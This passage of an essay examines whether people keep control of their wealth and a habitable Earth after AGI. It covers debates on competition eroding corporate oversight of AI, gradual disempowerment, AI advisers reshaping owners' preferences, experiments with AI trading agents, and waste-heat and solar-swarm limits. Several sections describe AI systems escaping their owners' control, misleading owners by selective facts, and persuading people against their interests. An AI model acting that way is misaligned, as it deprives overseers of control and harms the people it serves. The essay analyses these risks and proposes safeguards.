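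Critch worried more about the early years. Companies that cared only about growth might gain advantages too small to alarm regulators, and others would copy or invest in them. Critch also thought companies would find it easier to cooperate on a simple goal, such as producing more, than on anything as complicated as human values. Christiano asked for an example, pointing out that an American manufacturer loses money if it shares its methods with Chinese rivals. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But a company loyal to its shareholders could presumably make the same deal.

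How far competition can weaken oversight depends on how much the oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies would each double in size every year, but one slows down for board meetings. If the meetings cut its growth rate by a fiftieth, it is 13% smaller than its rival after ten years. If they cut its growth rate in half, it is a thirty-second of its rival's size. A board that takes a week over each decision hardly delays a company that plans a year ahead, but it could severely hold back one that changes its plans every hour. The board could avoid most of the delay by setting a few general rules, provided it could trust the AI to follow them.

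Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, thought governments could stop the process even if boards couldn't. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding their own extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. Only a few leaders would have to agree on a response. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which has gone better than slowing climate change. Stopping the process would be harder if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers.

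Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until people died out this century. Shulman conceded that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. They never settled whether competition could ruin owners whose AI systems were loyal. Christiano and Shulman thought this would take an extreme failure of alignment, while Critch thought small lapses and failed bargains between companies could be enough.

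A shareholder might not be able to tell whether her company was loyal to her. In a boom, loyal and disloyal companies would both reinvest nearly all their profits, so she would find out only when she asked for money.

### Why governments might not step in

Shulman's answer depends on governments still wanting to protect people, or at least their own leaders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because all three need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, people could lose influence over all three, and each loss would make the others worse.

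An AI company could spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules and on making automation popular, as tobacco companies once did for cigarettes. Weaker rules would then raise its profits further. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to resist the lobbying, and people who got their news and companionship from AI systems might find it harder to organise opposition.

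If the state replaces lost wages with public payments, people can afford to eat, but they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need if human customers became a tiny part of the economy. This seems unlikely while people's total spending stays high, because even a tiny share of a vast economy should keep plenty of bakeries open, unless land and energy become too expensive.

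In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argued that humans would still be the owners, and would stay informed, if AI systems didn't tell outrageous lies, if they got no strong rights before people could trust them, and if there was no world war. The critic said owners would then see what their AI systems were doing and could replace those systems. The critic also asked how shareholders were supposed to lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed the starving.

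One of the paper's authors replied, "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing," and added that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. AI systems could also mislead people without lying, by choosing which facts to show them. An executive who noticed their company doing harm could stop it there, but not at its competitors. The critic agreed that shareholders know little, but pointed out that companies still mostly serve shareholders' interests. That is good evidence about companies run by people, whom other people can sue, dismiss and understand, but it may not apply to companies run by AI.

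In another online exchange, a sceptic estimated how much keeping people in charge might set back an AI company. Suppose a careful company is anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. It stops for a month to make its AI loyal, which lowers its chance of finishing first from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. If the work succeeds half the time, its owners win and stay in control 1 time in 6. That is a large setback, but it happens only once, and a loyal AI could then compete as hard as any other. Critch's argument is much stronger if the company has to stop repeatedly, for example because every new AI system needs the same work.

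*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the most convincing versions of the theory either require misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. In the second case, everyone else would depend on whatever those few chose to pay them.

### Children with money

Owners could also lose their money if AI systems changed what those owners wanted. In a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit criticises economists who model life after AGI as if people's preferences were stable and the state would always enforce their property rights. One of the works the essay criticises is Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Kulveit says economic models reduce the world to about ten numbers and a few equations, so most of the difficulty is in choosing what to leave out.

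Kulveit suggests that far more capable AI systems might influence adults as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. Parents can change what the child wants by threatening or tricking her, but often they only have to explain the consequences or show her something new. The law gives children special protection because they are so easily influenced, and nobody would model an economy of children under ten as if each child could look after her own interests. Kulveit thinks adults might need similar protection, though it might not work. A reader replied that liberal societies already restrict addictive products and remain mostly free.

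Suppose an AI adviser gets the retiree interested in expensive hobbies, and she starts spending $40,000 a year instead of $15,000, choosing every purchase herself. If her savings earn 5% a year and her spending rises 2% a year, her $500,000 runs out after about 16 years without anyone stealing from her.

The essay also uses a calculation to illustrate overconfidence. If a forecast relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6% of the time. But this treats the assumptions as independent, and a forecast could still be right if some of them were wrong. For example, people might be easy to influence but still able to afford food if their advisers wanted them to prosper.

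A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only follows people's preferences can't make them wiser. If an owner tells it not to question her favourite investment, it won't. Its developers could build it to steer her towards choices she would approve of on reflection, but then the AI would be in control. Another commenter thought people who took good advice would keep their influence, so if only 1% did, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but not disappear. That might be enough for humanity to survive, but it wouldn't cover the living costs of the other 99%.

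### What AI agents do with people's money now

So far, AI advice seems to have helped some investors. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Using the assistant raised people's investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified. On $500,000, 0.43 points is $2,150 a year.

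The results were worse when researchers asked AI to pick stocks. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily recommendations from several language models. The models chose undiversified portfolios, mostly of companies getting a lot of media attention, and earned no statistically significant extra return. The two findings are compatible, because a model that picks individual stocks on request may still suggest index funds to someone who asks how to invest.

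Even a bank can find it hard to tell whether an AI manager is any good. JPMorgan tested eight agents on historical data, and all beat a traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). But the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated, Shaw reports in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (2026). A model trained on text about past markets may have picked investments that its training data showed had done well.

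Some people are already letting agents trade for them. Moomoo, a trading platform, began offering this in April 2026, and its American chief executive said in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents might make 20% of its trades by the end of the year.

The best evidence on whether owners can judge their agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget and had an AI interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the bargaining, and their owners could not step in. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000.

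Anthropic also ran three more copies of the market. In two of the four, it secretly gave each person an even chance of having a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

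People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, while people with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. If agents someday negotiated the price of food, rent and power too, and a weak agent paid 12% more for all of it, a $15,000 habitat would cost $16,800. The retiree might still be satisfied with her agent, but she would need $560,000 instead of $500,000.

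This was a small trial among colleagues. Both models were working for their owners, so it shows what happens when one side's agent is less able. An agent that served someone else could do more damage. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that people with weaker agents could lose a lot of money to those with stronger ones in simulated consumer markets, and that an agent's odd behaviour could cost its owner money.

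AI can also change people's minds in conversation. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. The debates were about public issues, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would handle their savings, but GPT-4 was far less capable than today's models.

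### Trusts, default funds and auditors

A trust could protect the retiree from being talked out of her money. A trustee would hold her shares and have a legal duty to manage them for her. If the trust's rules allowed her $15,000 a year, rising with the price of food, rent and power, she could not take $40,000 even if a chatbot persuaded her to. The trustee could also buy her a home and half an acre of farmland. But a trustee who relied on AI advice might be no better at judging it than she was, and a court can act only if somebody notices a problem.

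Swedish law already treats professional managers differently from AI agents that savers build themselves. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* explains that a licensed firm must check that an investment suits the client, handle complaints and accept responsibility. Savers who build their own agents get none of these protections, and public AI tools have no duty to act in their interest. One licensed Swedish service, in which an algorithm picks individual shares, requires at least a million kronor, or roughly $100,000.

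A default fund would put people's money into a broad, cheap index fund and reinvest part of the income unless they chose otherwise. People who never asked for advice would still get a decent portfolio, and a fund that rarely traded would be less likely to join a mass sell-off. Realtid warns that millions of agents using similar models and data might all sell at once, as supposedly independent trading programs did in 2007.

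Index funds might help with the problem that Critch describes. Each board is afraid to keep its checks while its rivals abandon theirs, but a large fund owns shares in many competing companies and could ask them all to keep their checks. Competition law might treat this as collusion, and the fund would have no influence over private companies. Spreading money across the companies in the fund wouldn't help if they had all already escaped their owners' control.

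Independent auditors could catch poor performance that owners miss. They could repeat a deal with different agents, as Anthropic did, or compare an agent's choices with a mathematical ideal, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does for supply contracts. The paper's method can show whether an agent creates value, gives it away to the other side, or destroys it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. Nobody has a similar formula for running a steel company, where auditors might need years to tell bad management from bad luck.

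Auditors would probably need AI to keep up with AI-run companies. Anthropic has already tried having one AI supervise another. Its AI agent Claudius runs small shops in the company's offices in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic gave it an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* called the results mixed. An AI supervisor may fix problems that are easy to count but miss others, especially if it is built on the same model as the agent it supervises.

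Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries without such rules could also outcompete those that have them.

### Asking for the money

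Owners can test their control by regularly taking money out and spending it on food, rent and power. Ten years of dividends don't guarantee that a company will keep paying, but owners who have never received any have no evidence that it would pay them. If a company earns 30% a year and pays out three percentage points of that, it will be about 21% smaller after ten years than if it had paid nothing. That is a modest sacrifice for finding out early whether the owners still control the company, though competitors that pay nothing would grow faster.

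Repeated delays in paying owners would be a warning, and so would payment in a currency that only other automated companies accept. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Those numbers would probably rise even if owners were still in control, so it would help to know how often boards overrule their AI managers and how long the changes take to happen. It would also help to track the share of output that goes to people. In the American economy, consumer spending now makes up about 70%. That share would naturally fall during an investment boom, but it would be much more worrying if it kept falling after owners asked for bigger dividends.

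## Air, climate and sunlight, which nobody can buy alone

Suppose the retiree's shares pay enough to live on, the courts protect her property, and she owns a house and half an acre of farmland. She could still lose her habitat if summers became too hot for her or her crops, because she can't buy cooler weather for her field even if she can buy an air conditioner.

A stable climate is what economists call a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Markets supply too few public goods because people who don't pay get them anyway. If the retiree spent $10,000 on cutting emissions, nearly all of the benefit would go to the other 8 billion people.

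Market prices also leave out external costs, which are harms a deal does to people who have no part in it. When a data centre buys electricity from a gas power station, both companies gain, but the emissions slightly warm the climate for everyone. In Critch's production web scenario, ordinary trade uses up people's air and water as a by-product.

### Paying the polluter to stop

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that polluters and their victims can sometimes settle disputes themselves. Suppose smoke from a generator costs a farmer $30,000 a year in lost crops, and a filter would cost $20,000 a year. If the farmer has a legal right to clean air, the operator buys the filter. If the operator has a right to pollute, the farmer can pay for the filter and still save $10,000 a year. The smoke stops either way, as long as bargaining costs little and both sides know who holds the right. But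 the farmer is $20,000 a year poorer if the operator holds it.

Suppose warming costs each of 8 billion people $100 a year, and stopping it would cost $25 each. Everyone would gain if everyone paid, but each person would gain more by letting the others pay. Collecting the money from people in some 200 countries might also cost more than $25 per person. It is also unclear who should pay whom, because no court with worldwide authority has decided whether people have a right to a stable climate or companies have a right to change it.

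Bargaining also fails when the victims are too poor. If AI systems held 99.9% of all wealth and could gain another 1% by overheating the planet, people could offer everything they owned to stop them and still match only about a tenth of that gain. People's survival could depend on whether they start with the right to a stable climate, because the AI systems would then need their consent, and people could refuse.

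### Sixty times today's energy use

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a chip, a truck or a kettle. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, which is under 0.02% of the roughly 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the heat from human activity at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

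Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would be 1.2 × 10^15 watts, or 60 times today's energy use. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would get there in

ln 60 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 16 years

A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured in kelvins above absolute zero. If x is the extra heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, the Earth warms until

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + x)^(1/4)

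The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins (15°C), so an extra 1% of heat warms it directly by 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.7°C.

Feedbacks would add to this warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam leave out these effects and say their formula probably underestimates the warming. An extra 1% is about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect a doubling to warm the Earth by about 3°C in the long run, so the eventual warming would be nearer 1.8°C than 0.7°C.

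The table applies the formula to three danger levels that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

| Direct warming | Possible result | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | Similar to several decades of recent warming | 60 times | 207 | 16 |
| 6°C | Collapse of many species | 520 times | 315 | 24 |
| 12°C | Heat makes large regions unlivable for people | 1,060 times | 352 | 27 |
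| 42°C | The Earth starts to lose its oceans | 4,340 times | 423 | 32 |

At 30% growth, warming goes from a mild problem to making the planet unlivable in about 11 years. Errors in the physics hardly change the dates. If feedbacks multiply the warming by two and a half, it reaches 6°C after 20 years instead of 24.

Growth might be faster than 30%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. It estimates that physical output could double about once a year, although the boom would take several years to get going. If energy use doubled every year, it would be 64 times as high after six years.

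Naudé (2026) calculates in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that economic growth of 35% a year would boil the oceans about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence, or 30 years if energy use grows only nine-tenths as fast as the economy. The method comes from the physicist Tom Murphy. According to UC San Diego's *Outer Limits*, Murphy presents his own version, in which the oceans boil after 400 years of ordinary growth, as an illustration and not a prediction. Something would stop the growth long before the oceans boiled, but it might not stop before the planet became too hot for people, since machines might tolerate temperatures that would kill a person.

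### Could growth continue without the heat?

Economists often reply that an economy can grow without using more energy. Malani, in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, describes a long dispute between natural scientists, who stress that resources are finite, and economists, who expect better technology and substitutes to overcome those limits. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* takes a middle position, modeling an economy that can keep growing, but only if it deals with its waste heat.

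Chips could become far more energy-efficient. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) estimates that today's computers use between a million and a billion times the theoretical minimum energy. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would let computing grow by 30% a year for 53 years with no extra heat. But steel mills and trucks have much less room to improve, and cheaper computing might lead people and AI systems to use more of it.

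Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that AI could offset its own heat by cutting waste elsewhere, such as by finding better routes for cargo ships. That could help at first, but these savings can't exceed the energy people use now. Once energy use had grown 60-fold, an economy growing at 30% a year would add today's total use again about every three weeks.

Solar power adds heat to the Earth because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu consider it safe on the grounds that it only redirects heat the Earth was getting anyway, which isn't quite true. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and a panel reflects 5%, the panel absorbs an extra 25% of the light. If it turns 20% of the light into electricity, each watt of electricity adds about 1.25 watts of heat, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. Balbi and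 Lingam get 0.3 watts for a perfect panel. Solar power therefore delays the heat limit, but it is also limited by land. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026) puts the output of panels on all the world's land at about 6 × 10^15 watts, 300 times today's energy use, but covering that much land would leave people no fields.

### Which limits are close

Carbon dioxide would become a problem much sooner than waste heat. Each trillion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45°C, and fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes a year. If those emissions grew by 30% a year, they would cause another 1°C of warming in about 11 years. After 16 years, they would have added about 4°C, six times the direct effect of the waste heat. Binder expects climate damage to limit the use of coal and gas long before supplies run out.

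An oxygen shortage is a remote problem. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fuel uses about 40 billion tonnes a year. American workplace rules treat air with less than 19.5% oxygen as deficient, compared with the normal 20.9%. At sea level, air with 19.5% oxygen gives a person about as much oxygen as normal air does at 600 metres. Lowering the atmosphere to that level would require using up about 80,000 billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all known coal, oil and gas would use only about a third of that.

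Industry could compete with people for fresh water, because evaporating about 1.5 litres carries away a kilowatt-hour of heat. People can access roughly 12,500 cubic kilometres of river and groundwater a year and already take about 4,000. If industry cooled itself entirely by evaporation, it would need the remaining 8,500 or so once energy use had grown about 33-fold. Companies have alternatives, though, including air cooling and seawater. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes three or four kilowatt-hours of energy, and evaporating the resulting fresh water carries away nearly 700 kilowatt-hours of heat per cubic metre. Water shortages are therefore likely to be local, and worst for farms and towns far from the sea.

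| Shared input | Level used here | Growth needed | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (carbon dioxide) | Another 1°C of warming | 16 times today's burning | 11 |
| Fresh water | All accessible water in use | 33 times today's energy use | 13 |
| Climate (waste heat) | 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 times today's energy use | 16 |
| Oxygen | 19.5% of the air | 530 times today's burning, more than fuel allows | 24 |
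| Sunlight | 1% dimmer | 190 billion times today's energy use | 99 |

For now, AI produces very little waste heat. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports a projection that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050. But electricity is about a fifth of all the energy people use, so even doubling today's electricity supply would leave waste heat far below 0.1% of sunlight.

### How fast the Sun could go dim

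Industry might grow much faster in space than on Earth, although the last row of the table assumes it grows no faster. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could take Mercury apart and turn half of it into a swarm of solar collectors. In this scenario, the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space. After five years, that material has become new collectors, which send back power for more digging. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

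People on Earth would notice the dimming very late. Drescher calculates that sunlight would be almost unchanged through year 27 and a few per cent weaker by the end of year 28, with most of the loss in the last two or three years. If sunlight stayed 3% weaker, the formula gives direct cooling of about 2°C, which feedbacks could eventually increase to about 5°C, almost as much as in the last ice age. The sky would be dark before the Earth cooled that far, because the oceans would take decades to cool.

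Drescher expects the Earth to freeze, but that depends on where the swarm's heat goes. The collectors eventually have to give off the energy they absorb, and some of it could reach the Earth as infrared radiation. The planet might then end up dark but warm, though crops can't grow in infrared light.

The swarm's builders could avoid blocking the Earth's sunlight by leaving an empty ring, so that no collector ever passed between the Earth and the Sun. Drescher also calculates that this would lose only one part in 25,000 of the swarm's output, but the calculation treats the Sun as a point. Because the Sun is a disc half a degree wide in our sky, keeping all of it in view would take a ring covering about 0.7% of the swarm. People with 0.1% of the solar system's income couldn't pay for that, even though they could pay for the sunlight the Earth receives two million times over.

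A smaller gap that moved with the Earth would cost about one part in 74,000, which the same people could afford about 70 times over. The collectors would need engines to move out of the way, and somebody would have to maintain the engines for as long as anyone lived on Earth.

Builders could also put the swarm of collectors farther from the Sun. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that the collectors would have to extend beyond the Earth's orbit for life here to survive. A partial sphere at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power and would warm the Earth by less than 3°C, which would still need a remedy.

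### The price of a private climate

Someone who can't rely on the shared environment could try to live in a sealed habitat, and the International Space Station shows what that involves. The station weighs about 420 tonnes and usually houses seven people, or about 60 tonnes per person. Its solar panels supply about 14 kilowatts per person, although much of that runs experiments. It recycles about 98% of its water but recovers only around half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide people breathe out, and its food comes from Earth. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the station, or more than $400 million per resident.

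Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, was built to grow everything its residents needed. Eight people moved into its three acres in 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew most of their food but lost a lot of weight. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it, and the oxygen level fell from 20.9% to about 14% in 16 months, until managers pumped in more. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out. The complex cost about $200 million to build, or $25 million per resident, and its energy cost about $125,000 per resident a year.

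Later projects recycled materials more reliably. Starting in 2017, two groups of four volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, for a total of 370 days. The system recycled about 98% of its materials, but it was still an experiment with a large staff outside.

Sixty tonnes of ordinary steel costs about $50,000, so nearly all the expense of a space station comes from design, assembly, testing, launch and repair. Automation would cut most of these costs. A habitat on Earth wouldn't need to be launched, and it could filter outside air instead of making its own oxygen.

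Energy would be harder to save. If outdoor crops failed, growing one person's food under efficient lamps would take about five kilowatts. The home would use another kilowatt and pumping out the heat another two, for a total of eight. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the off-grid solar price from the earlier estimates, that costs $14,000 a year. A retiree whose returns beat her rising costs by three percentage points would need about $470,000 more capital, nearly doubling the $500,000 she needed before. Machines might make panels and batteries 90% cheaper, which would cut the bill to $1,400. But the panels would need 0.08 acre of land, which would add $8,000 a year at a rent of $100,000 an acre, and they wouldn't work at all if the swarm had blocked the Sun.

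Food from microbes would cut the five kilowatts to about half a kilowatt, if people could stay healthy on it. Either way, a sealed home depends on pumps that must never stop. It also has to get rid of its heat, which gets harder as the air outside gets hotter.

The planet could cope if everyone lived like this. Eight billion people using eight kilowatts each would release about three times as much heat as people do now, or 0.05% of the solar energy the Earth absorbs. The greater danger is that only the rich would move in and would then have less reason to support limits that protect everybody else.

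### Capping heat and emissions

A world cap on added heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight would still allow energy use to grow 60-fold. Governments could give each person an equal allowance of 150 kilowatts. Someone who needed eight kilowatts could rent the other 142 to machines, which would bring in about $12,000 a year at one cent per kilowatt-hour. The allowance would settle Coase's question of who holds the rights by giving them to people, and it would pay most when demand for energy to expand machine activity was highest. But it would pay nothing until energy use approached the cap, so it couldn't replace anyone's wages before then.

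The United States, China, the European Union and India use about 60% of the world's energy, so a cap would need at least their agreement. Satellites could detect cheating, because nobody can hide that much heat, but punishing it would be harder. Binder argues that a ban on automated industry would fail because the profits would be enormous and some country would always allow such industry.

A cap is less strict than a ban, but countries would be similarly tempted to cheat, because a country that cheated would get all of the extra growth and suffer only its share of the warming. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year. After ten years, a country that kept burning them could have grown about 1,000-fold, and one that stopped only 32-fold.

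The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country joined, but it helped that only a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were fairly cheap, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Trade restrictions might also work for an agreement on energy if its members had a larger combined economy than the countries outside it, but they wouldn't work against a country that could make everything it needed.

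Governments might instead try to cancel the heat by reflecting some sunlight away. Reflecting 1% of sunlight would offset a 60-fold rise in energy use, and one large country could probably pay for that alone. But crops would get less light, and the reflecting area would have to keep growing as fast as industry did.

### Reserving land and sunlight

A country can reserve farmland without other countries' agreement and enforce the rule in its own courts. Crops cover about 12% of all land. If solar panels for machines would otherwise cover all land, setting aside the cropland would reduce the machines' power by 12%, a loss that an economy growing at 30% a year would make up in six months. Keeping today's livestock pasture as well would raise the reserved share to more than a third of all land, and growth would make up that loss in a little under two years. Where courts still work, reserving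 land would therefore protect it with little loss to the economy, but it wouldn't stop the reserved fields from heating up.

To keep sunlight reaching the Earth, everyone able to launch solar collectors would have to agree to leave a ring of space empty. This would reduce their output by 0.7%, or about ten days' growth at 30% a year. That loss is too small to be a good reason to refuse, but any single builder could gain by filling part of the ring while the others left it empty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but sets no limit on shading the Earth. Enforcing such a limit would require someone strong enough to remove other people's collectors.

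*On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, similarly argues that competing groups would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, while a coordinated civilisation might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. It predicts that either would convert the Sun within 10,000 years, because the machines could later be put to other uses. That argument is weaker for a civilisation that includes people, since repurposing the machines would not bring back anyone who had died without sunlight.

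### Moving industry off the Earth

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much energy and capacity to get rid of heat as the Earth. Computer chips are an obvious thing to move into space, because they can send their results back by radio.

Zhu and Zhu point out that it is hard to cool things in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at room temperature gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need just over a square kilometre of radiator. Launching the data centre also heats the Earth. A large rocket might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, which releases about 500 million joules per kilogram of cargo. If each kilogram did 50 watts of computing in orbit, it would take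 about four months to keep as much heat off the planet as its launch released.

Companies would move to space without a treaty if it were cheaper. Otherwise, they would need a heat cap or tax to push them, with the same enforcement problems. The move could also come too late. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* finds that within fifty years, a swarm based around Mars could supply as much power as the world used in 2019. At 30% annual growth, industry on Earth would reach the 1% heat level in 16 years and 12°C of direct warming in 27. Automated construction might be far quicker, as in the plan for Mercury, but then Earth's sunlight would need protection sooner.

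### Signs of trouble

Heat from sources other than sunlight now equals about 0.017% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If that heat grew 30% a year, it would pass 0.1% in about seven years, when the direct warming would still be too small to feel, and 1% about nine years later. If a treaty took ten years to negotiate, talks would have to start before the heat reached 0.1% to finish before it reached 1%.

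Emissions would give an earlier warning. If automated factories ran mostly on coal and gas because their owners feared falling behind, that would be good evidence that countries couldn't keep to a heat cap either. In space, the warning would come when collectors started building more collectors with no binding rule to protect the Earth's sunlight. On the timetable for Mercury, people who waited until the Sun visibly changed would have about three years left to act.
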